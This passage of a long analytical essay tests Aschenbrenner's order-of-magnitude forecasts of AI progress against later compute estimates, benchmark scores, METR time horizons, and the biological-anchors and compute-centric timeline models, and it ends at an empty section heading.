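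The audit covers the AI industry better than it covers the models themselves. Aschenbrenner's trend implied about $300 billion of AI investment in 2025, and the four largest spenders alone planned about $320 billion, though not all of it was for AI. The largest training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with the roughly 300,000 his trend implied. The audit does not assess whether capability kept up with investment or cluster size.

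### The count in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three and a half years after GPT-4, when the rule projected a gain of 3.5 OOMs in effective compute. Astra's training run probably used between 6e26 and 4e27 FLOP, or 1.5 to 2.3 OOMs more than GPT-4's. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year would add another 1.7 OOMs, for a total of 3.1 to 3.9. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, or 1.8 OOMs above GPT-4, and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example.

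The forecast is in the middle of that range, but the range is based almost entirely on estimates. The physical compute estimate relies on a chip count and assumptions about the training run, and the algorithmic estimate relies on a rate that Ho and colleagues derived from models up to 2023.

The best models may also have caught up with the largest. According to *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, another forum post, the first notably larger models to make full use of current techniques appeared only in late 2025. It names Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the likely cases and estimates that they are about as large as 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute would justify. If they used that much compute, they were 1.0 to 1.4 OOMs above GPT-4 after 2.7 years, close to the 1.35 that Aschenbrenner's rule gives for physical compute.

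### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a public test of what one more order of magnitude of pre-training adds. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters. The model does not reason at length before it answers, so its scores show the effect of scale more clearly than later models' scores do.

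OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's standard chatbot model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
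| General knowledge in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, with the largest gains in mathematics and factual knowledge. Its rate of false answers on SimpleQA was 37.1%, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. More pre-training would be expected to improve factual knowledge, since a larger model can store more facts. But a small model trained to reason did far better than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and programming.

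GPT-4.5 had a cool reception. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. OpenAI called it "not a replacement for GPT‑4o" and was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers. One reason was its price, which Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, lists as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o.

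Willison also quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had used GPT-4.5 for a few days and put its pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. Karpathy wrote that "everything is a little bit better", but in ways that were hard to point to. When he asked the public to choose between answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, GPT-4o won four rounds out of five. OpenAI's testers had preferred GPT-4.5 in 57% to 63% of cases.

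Karpathy did not see this as new. He remembered a hackathon two years earlier where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5 and had trouble finding any. If the step to GPT-4 was also hard to see in single answers, a lukewarm first impression was weak evidence that scaling had stopped working.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in an interview that GPT-4.5 was where the company had expected the next order of magnitude to be. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but an outside check supports his claim. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a line relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for eight of Meta's Llama 3 models. These models came out within eight months of each other, so they presumably used similar methods.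 Extended to GPT-4.5's compute, the line predicted scores at or slightly below those the model achieved.

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it took around 3.6e25 FLOP. GPT-4.5 is only about 0.8 OOM beyond that, which makes the extrapolation modest. However, GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training, which may have raised its scores. One reader pointed out that this effect is hard to separate from the effect of more compute without access to the base models.

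According to tmychow, GPT-4.5 disappointed people because they compared it with OpenAI's recent models, when the right comparison was the original GPT-4. OpenAI had released several improved models since GPT-4, so few people were still using the original by 2025. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the Epoch AI capabilities index, 11.4 points above the original GPT-4 but only 8.3 above the latest GPT-4o. o3-mini, which was about 50 times cheaper, had reached 141.5 a month earlier.

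GPT-4.5 supports the claim that another order of magnitude of effective compute still makes models better, but it also shows why a lab on a limited budget would spend its money elsewhere.

### GPT-5 and the time horizon

Six months later, GPT-5 scored 150 on the index, 12 points above GPT-4.5, although OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it and focused on post-training instead. Ranking the two models by physical compute would have put them in the wrong order.

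Epoch AI compared the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Few benchmarks cover both steps, but METR's time horizon does. It grew 36-fold in the first step and 25-fold in the second. The second step took a little less time, so the horizon doubled about every six and a half months in both.

Physical compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but probably less than tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

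The 25 comes from METR's original set of tasks. On the larger set of January 2026, the factor rises to 61. METR's later figures continue upwards:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 200 |
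| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 270 |

(METR's correction of March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.)

Time horizons grew 88- to 135-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The growth since GPT-4 exceeded that with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By this measure, the second jump was complete less than three years after GPT-4 and almost two years before Aschenbrenner's deadline.

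This measurement fails for Mythos Preview. METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable, because a horizon estimate requires tasks long enough for the model to fail at, and METR has few. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated about 40 hours for Mythos, using the relation between METR's results and an index that Anthropic computes for its own models. The longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours, so the current tasks can't be used to check this estimate.

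The 50% threshold also makes the models look more dependable than they are. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for 50% success (a figure from before the correction) but only about one hour for 80%. An employer who needs an 80% success rate would have to give the model much shorter jobs.

### Faster progress after September 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then, the highest score on the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If that slower trend had continued, the highest score would have reached about 145 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

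Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether such a change in pace is real or just a result of where someone splits the data. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to four measures of capability. They started with only the early data, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test.

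On three of the measures (the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined score from mathematics tests), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers are more confident that progress sped up than they are about the exact shape of the curve. They also warn that "reasoning models" is a loose label. Around the same time, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning and to spend more compute on each answer, and the researchers can't separate the effects of these changes with their data.

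The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The researchers suggest that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But they had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a change.

The speed-up might not extend to other kinds of work, because reinforcement learning needs a signal for whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can easily check a numerical answer or run a program's tests millions of times, but it's hard to automate judgments about whether a business plan is sound or a research question is worth asking. Developers have therefore concentrated on mathematics and programming, which make up most of the three measures that accelerated. WeirdML complicates this account because it is also a programming test.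 Perhaps the faster progress is limited to tasks set up like those in training.

Progress is uneven even between the two favoured fields. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1.

### On time, or for other reasons

These results can be read in two ways. One reading is that Aschenbrenner was right, because effective compute has grown at about the rate he expected and a second jump in capability is arriving on schedule or early. The other is that the jump is arriving mostly because of reasoning and reinforcement learning, which his count of base-model OOMs leaves out.

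Anyone who accepts the first reading has to explain why progress on the index more than doubled in speed in late 2024, when nothing suggests that growth in effective compute, as he counts it, did the same. They also have to explain why the time horizon completed its second jump so early. By February 2026 the rule gave 2.9 OOMs, whereas the first jump had taken about five.

The index gives a rough estimate of how far the count falls short. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, physical compute rose by about 1 OOM and algorithmic efficiency, at 3x a year, by 0.9. The score rose by 11.4 points, or about 6 per OOM. At that rate, Astra's 40-point lead over GPT-4 would take nearly 7 OOMs, but the count for late 2026 is only 3.1 to 3.9. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points, so the lead could require anywhere from 5 to 9 OOMs, which is still more than the count.

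The roughly 3 missing OOMs are about what Aschenbrenner guessed longer thinking might add. This may be a coincidence, but he described the source of the extra progress in advance. *From GPT-4 to AGI* suggests that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, check their work and use far more tokens on a problem, and o1 appeared three months later. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the essays' predictions, counts this among their best forecasts. Another was that models would solve GPQA within a generation or two. The best score was about 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since reached 94.3%.

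The second reading also has a problem, because larger base models still seem to matter. GPT-4.5 was on the trend for pre-training, and tmychow cites evidence from open models that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pre-training. More recently, Mythos Preview made six months' progress in two months, by Anthropic's index. Todd thinks one of the two most likely explanations is an unusually large training run, since the model's price suggests it is about five times as large as its predecessor. The other is chance. If reasoning had replaced scale as the source of progress, developers would have little reason to build such large models.

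The first jump also included some unhobbling, so it was not pure scaling either. This supports the essay's broader claim that compute, algorithms and unhobbling all contribute, but it doesn't justify predicting the size of a jump by counting OOMs. If models can make a jump of the expected size with well under five OOMs, the number of OOMs did not determine the size of the jump.

The second reading therefore fits the evidence better. It also implies that the faster pace will last only as long as developers can keep extending the new methods. If reasoning brought only a temporary boost, the index's growth should eventually slow towards its earlier 6 points a year. That had not happened by September 2026. Astra's score was within a point of the 14-point-a-year trend that Epoch AI had fitted to models released up to June.

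## How long the growth can last, and how orders of magnitude become dates

Counting OOMs gives a rate of progress. To turn that rate into a date for AGI, a forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute AGI requires and how long the rate will hold. Aschenbrenner discusses both in an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He used to think it unreasonable to put so much probability on AGI arriving this decade, since that seemed to treat his own time as special. He changed his mind when he decided that he should spread his uncertainty about what AGI requires over OOMs of effective compute instead of over years.

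He estimates that effective compute will grow by more than ten OOMs this decade, whereas Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip power, gave 1 to 1.5 a decade even at its best. He expects progress to be slow after the early 2030s. By then a training cluster may cost $100 billion or $1 trillion, and spending could then grow only about as fast as the economy, at 2% a year. Chip designers will have used up most of the one-off gains from specialising chips for AI and using lower-precision numbers. Algorithmic progress is harder to predict, but he thinks it will slow once most talented scientists already work on AI. He says that if AGI doesn't arrive during this period of rapid growth, it might be a long way off.

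### A worked example

Aschenbrenner doesn't give a probability distribution, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose AGI needs somewhere between 0 and 12 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4 and every amount in that range is equally likely. Effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2029, then by 0.25 a year. (The slower rate is roughly Moore's law plus as much again from algorithms.)

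Each year before 2030 covers a twelfth of the range and so gets a probability of 8.3%. Each later year gets 2.1%. The seven fast years add up to 58%, and the other 42% is spread over the 20 years to the end of 2049. Changing the assumptions gives:

| Width of the range (OOMs) | OOMs a year before 2030 | OOMs a year from 2030 | Probability before 2030 | Even odds by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
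| 12 | 1 | 0.25 | 58% | 2028 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 88% | 2026 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 35% | 2041 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 29% | 2039 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 58% | 2028 |

The width of the range and the rate before 2030 determine how much probability falls in this decade. The rate after 2030 affects only how far into the future the remaining probability extends. Widening the range from 12 to 20 OOMs moves the median by 13 years, but the most likely single years are still in the 2020s. This is why Aschenbrenner can accept disagreement about the median and still insist on the most likely year.

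The 58% also includes years that have already passed. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the first four OOMs were not enough, and the required amount must lie in the remaining eight. Three of those come before 2030, so the probability for the rest of the decade is 3/8, or 38%. Each remaining fast year then has a 12.5% chance instead of 8.3%, but fewer of them are left.

All of this assumes that some amount of effective compute is enough for AGI, and that this amount could well be close to what developers have now. Someone confident that AGI needs at least 8 OOMs more than GPT-4 can accept every growth rate in the first row and still give AGI no chance of arriving this decade.

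### Cotra's biological anchors

Long before Aschenbrenner, forecasters tried to derive a date for AGI from the compute it would require. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computers with the brain. In 1988 he predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

The most detailed attempt to put a distribution on the need came from Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution, using the algorithms of 2020. For her main hypotheses she used the formula

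training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses for each second of thought at human speed. Cotra set it at about 1e16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, around 3e14. K and α set how many training examples a model of that size needs. H is the horizon, or how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, since anything from a second to several years seemed plausible. Her median estimate of the compute needed ranged from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP, depending on H.

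She then combined these hypotheses with three others:

| Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|
| Compute a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 15% |
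| Compute performed by all animal brains during evolution | 10% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

Cotra also adjusted for the compute that developers could already afford. She reasoned that if 1e23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained such a model, so she set the probability to zero below that level and reduced it between there and 1e27. Removing the first four OOMs in the worked example is the same correction.

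If GPT-4's methods were ten times as efficient as those of 2020, its training was equivalent to about 2e26 FLOP with 2020 methods, and the five further OOMs in Aschenbrenner's forecast would bring that to 2e31. This is about Cotra's median for training a brain-sized model with quick feedback, but millions of times too little for one that needs feedback over months or years. Cotra and Aschenbrenner could therefore agree on every growth rate and still disagree about 2027, because Cotra thought training would probably require more than 2e31 FLOP.

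To get dates, Ajeya Cotra projected how spending, chip prices and algorithms would change. *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### What the critics said

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole method. According to the same blog's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he distrusted the anchors and expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, much as more spending on the technology of 1900 could not have produced an airliner. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions about how developers would build transformative AI, which Cotra had explicitly not made.

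A narrower objection has held up better. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her distribution spans more than 20 OOMs, and that she spent most of her time on it and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. Cotra had said this herself, and her forecast turned out to be most wrong about algorithms. She based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition and then lowered it.

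*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra, and Davidson after her, expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, while Epoch AI's figures imply 10.7x. These rates equal 0.56 and 1.03 OOMs a year. Starting from 2020, growth of 12 OOMs would take until about 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one. An error in the growth rate can therefore shift the projected date by a decade, even if the estimate of how many OOMs are needed is exactly right.

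The 10.7x a year, however, depends on a very uncertain rate of algorithmic progress. It combines 3.6x from physical compute with 3x from algorithms. If algorithms instead contribute 1.57x a year, as in the experiment on old and new training recipes, the total falls to 5.7x and the 12 OOMs take until about 2036. The blog post also treats reasoning models as too small a change to matter on a scale of 12 OOMs. That is doubtful, because progress on the capabilities index since GPT-4 has exceeded what the count would predict by roughly 3 OOMs.

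Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates. Aschenbrenner's argument and the worked example have the same weakness. Both allow for uncertainty about how much effective compute is needed but treat its growth rate as fixed.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

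In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of compute requirements but modeled differently how the world reaches them. His best guess was that AI needs 4 OOMs more effective compute to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, though he found anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

In a simple version of his model, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 OOM a year at first. Part of that growth comes from using a larger share of the world's AI chips for one run. When that share can't rise further, growth drops to about 0.4 OOM a year, so crossing the gap takes about eight years. Modelling the bottlenecks in more detail lengthens this to 12 years, and letting AI take over part of the research shortens it to five. When he also varied the uncertain inputs, the median fell to three years.

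Davidson started from the same distribution as Cotra for how much compute AGI would need, but allowed for more spending and for AI speeding up its own development. His median date for AGI was 2043, by his estimate ten years earlier than Cotra's. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox later put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Davidson lists his model's main weaknesses. It assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough with 2020's algorithms, leaves out training data, and ignores delays between developing AI and using it. But it also includes the possibility that AI does enough research to keep growth fast after spending levels off, which the addendum's slow slog leaves out.

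### How long a training run can last

Some of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs, and that source is close to its limit. According to Epoch AI, training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020.

Very long runs don't pay because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose two runs must finish on the same day. The longer one has more time but has to start earlier, with older technology. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length t produces effective compute in proportion to

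t × e^(−gt)

This is largest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, or about 4x together. Then g = ln 4.05 = 1.4, and the best length is 1/1.4 = 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months.

On current trends, frontier training runs would reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4 a year to the growth in training compute, so without them that growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x. That is 0.55 OOM a year, still slightly above the 0.5 Aschenbrenner assumes. Developers could also make up the loss by using more chips.

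The limit comes sooner when algorithms improve faster. If they improve 10x a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the best length for a training run is only 4.6 months, which is within the range Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5. The formula assumes that a developer can't change the method or the chips during a run, but Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through.

### Chips and money

The largest training runs are growing faster than the chip industry. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with 5x a year for training compute. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of new computing power would double every year.

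The number of chips in a single run could keep growing like this for a while. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips are equivalent to about 250,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or 1.6% of the 16 million H100 equivalents that were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. Three more doublings would bring a run to about 12% of that total. But a laboratory also needs chips for experiments and customers, so its total supply must grow too.

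Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If two labs start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the industry.

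To keep growing at 4x a year after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI expects AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled every year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

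Such a speed-up isn't visible yet, but AI companies' revenues have grown quickly enough to pay for much more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

Compute would keep growing even if investment stopped growing, because developers would add chips to those they already had, and the same money would buy more computing power each year. But if chips kept improving at the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, new computing power would grow by only 0.17 OOM a year, a quarter of the historical rate for training runs. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that the progress made in the six years after ChatGPT's release would then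 take 20 to 25 years.

### Power and building time

In August 2024, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be possible by 2030. It expected electricity to run short first and chip manufacturing next. It also examined training data and the "latency wall", the limit that unavoidable delays put on the speed of a training run. Larger runs would need new power plants, more chip factories and fast connections between distant data centres.

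If trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, according to an April 2025 Epoch AI projection quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By comparison, all AI data centres in the United States together used about 5 gigawatts, according to the baseline estimate in Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*.

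Construction has kept up so far. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company internally forecasts low double digits for 2027. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the sites that could train a model in 2028 must already be under construction or close to it.

The biggest sites give an idea of what is physically possible:

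| Site | H100 equivalents | FLOP in a nine-month run | OOMs above GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI), late 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.2e28 | 2.7 |
| Hyperion (Meta), expected by January 2028 | 3.7 million | 2.9e28 | 3.1 |

The chip counts come from Epoch AI, and the FLOP figures are for a single run that uses the whole site at one-third utilization. If SpaceXAI started such a run on Colossus 2 in late 2026, it would finish before the end of 2027 with 2.7 OOMs more physical compute than GPT-4, near the top of Aschenbrenner's range of 2 to 3. So he was right about how much hardware developers would build. It is unclear whether anyone will use an entire site for one run, since SpaceXAI already rents some of its capacity to competitors.

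Epoch AI's figure for 2030 also still looks reachable. It is about seven times the compute Hyperion could supply in nine months, so after a training run there in 2028, compute would have to grow sevenfold in roughly two years. Reaching the figure from Astra's probable compute requires growth of 0.4 to 0.6 OOM a year, which is slower than the trend since 2020.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that growth could continue to 2030. It named investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown, and the automation of research as a possible reason for faster growth. By May 2026, however, Epoch AI's newsletter warned that compute growth was "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon." This warning is compatible with the earlier finding because it concerns how much of the economy the growth would take up, not whether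 the growth is possible.

### The shortage of text

More chips are of limited use in pre-training without more text. Aschenbrenner notes that Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, has more than 100 trillion, but removing duplicates in a relatively simple way leaves about 30 trillion. Public computer code is only a few trillion tokens.

By the Chinchilla study's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 30 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 1.5 trillion parameters. That training run takes roughly 6 × 1.5e12 × 3e13 = 2.7e26 FLOP, only a little more than GPT-4.5 probably used. Larger runs need either more text or several passes over the same text.

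Under the rule, compute grows with the square of the amount of text, because parameters grow along with it. Sixteen passes over the same text, about the useful limit, would therefore support 16² = 256 times as much compute as one pass, or about 7e28 FLOP. This estimate is generous because it treats the last pass as being as useful as the first. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 27 passes. Repeating the web could thus keep pre-training compute growing through most of the decade, with increasing waste, but probably not up to Epoch AI's 2030 figure.

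Developers can also use models to generate training material, or have models practise on problems. Aschenbrenner compares ordinary pre-training to skimming a mathematics textbook, whereas a student reads a few pages, thinks about them, discusses them with friends and tries exercises until the idea makes sense. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning, Aschenbrenner hopes, can help models learn more like the student. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, after being given a dictionary and a textbook in its prompt, which suggests that models can learn from little text. Developers still need a way to make such learning permanent.

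His other example is AlphaGo, which first imitated human Go players and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. Reasoning models have since begun to improve in a similar way, though mainly on work that a computer can check. *Slowdown After 2028* also reports signs that current reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the base model already had. If so, this training can't replace new text indefinitely, and the shortage of text would arrive at about the same time as the slowdown in compute.

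### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Slower compute growth would affect algorithms as well, because researchers need compute for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combined the two effects in a small model:

growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

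Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the right-hand side is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

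This requires s to stay constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models were trained with the same method but different amounts of compute. A single slope fitted the results well over about four OOMs, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The researchers don't consider this decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that projection, an AI system with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace.

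The model leaves out the possibility of AI replacing human researchers and speeding up progress without more compute, so the delays it projects hold only if that doesn't happen first. It also assumes a steady relationship between compute and horizons, which recent results cast doubt on. The horizon more than tripled in the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the seven-month doubling time behind the model would have given a factor of 1.8. Six months is a short period for judging a trend, but reasoning methods may have weakened the relationship.

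Even so, the argument in Aschenbrenner's addendum depends heavily on when growth slows. If growth in the worked example drops to 0.25 OOM a year at the start of 2028 instead of 2030, the probability of AGI before 2030 falls from 58% to 46%. Given that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the same change lowers the probability from 38% to 19%.

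## Whether a second jump would produce automated AI researchers

A second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 might not produce a system that can do an AI researcher's job. Counting orders of magnitude gives the size of the jump, but it doesn't establish that a jump of that size from GPT-4 is enough to reach an automated researcher.

Recent data give a partial test. Measured by METR's time horizon, models completed a second jump of the original size in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of measures of AI progress, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 1% of its own AI research and development in March 2026. By August the estimate was 26%. So a jump of that size was not enough on its own to produce automated AI researchers, although models took over much more of the work in the following months.

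### From expert to co-worker

Aschenbrenner's school-age analogy leads only to an expert who answers questions, which isn't enough to hold a research job. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he relies on unhobbling to turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company much like a new employee.

He says one obstacle is that the model doesn't know the job. He compares GPT-4 to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents, old messages or code, but who would be quite useful after a month. He suggests that developers could give a model this background by letting it read very long inputs.

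The model also needs time to work. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week is 240,000 tokens and a month is about a million. GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, or a few minutes. He attributes this to the internet having almost no complete records of what someone thought and did over a month of work, which left models with nothing to learn the skill from. Finally, the model must be able to use a computer as an employee would, to join video calls, send messages and run the company's software.

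He was right that chatbots would turn into agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Globaia. But he writes that a remote worker will need a base model better than GPT-4, though "possibly not even that much better". If so, when the remote worker arrives depends mainly on unhobbling, for which he has no trend line.

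He also insists that the system must be able to do the whole job. He needs this standard to argue next that millions of such systems could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. A system that does most of the job and leaves the rest to people would speed up research much less.

### What exams leave out

A researcher, unlike someone taking an exam, has to decide which question is worth months of work, design an experiment that could settle it, and judge whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the code has a bug.

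Epoch AI divided the work of researchers and engineers at leading labs into 62 tasks and rated how much of each one AI typically does. Globaia reports that AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People decide what to work on, what to release and how to allocate compute, though AI helps them think. Epoch AI describes the ratings as best guesses meant to start a discussion.

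Even in programming, automatic tests can overstate a model's ability. According to METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates, maintainers of the software in SWE-bench Verified would reject roughly half of the solutions by recent AI agents that pass the benchmark's tests. Few research results come with an automatic test, so the gap between a model's score and the quality of its work may be wider in research.

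Researchers also learn on the job. Someone who has spent a year on a project remembers which experiments failed and why, whereas a model has to reread its notes. One critic of short timelines doubts that more reinforcement learning will solve this, because skills trained in one field may not transfer to others. The critic cites chess, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rating of 1,033 on one leaderboard, while a mediocre tournament player has about 1,500.

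A shortage of compute for experiments is a different kind of limit. It doesn't stop a system from being a good researcher, but it reduces what an additional good researcher is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that research output depends equally on labour and compute:

output = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

With compute fixed, ten times as much labour multiplies output by 3.2, and a hundred times as much multiplies it by 10. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, more labour would add nothing. Limited compute is therefore a stronger objection to Aschenbrenner's claim about a decade of progress in a year than to his claim that models could do the job.

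The best reply to the objection about long projects is that people can divide them up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 post by a member of METR's staff, notes that a typical one-hour task is nearly impossible to subdivide. A project of several weeks usually has parts that produce their own results, and separate agents could work on each. The post therefore raises the question of whether a time horizon still makes sense for work of that length. It also gives a guess that by the end of 2026, AI agents will have a horizon of over 100 hours (two and a half working weeks) on METR's kind of software task.

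A horizon of weeks or months would be as long as most research projects. But a model with a 50% horizon of that length fails at about half of tasks that long, and someone has to identify the failures. Someone also has to divide the project into parts that together answer the original question. Dividing up research therefore shifts much of the difficulty to the person or system doing the dividing, and Epoch AI's ratings give AI the smallest role in that work.

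### Replacing the analogy with a threshold

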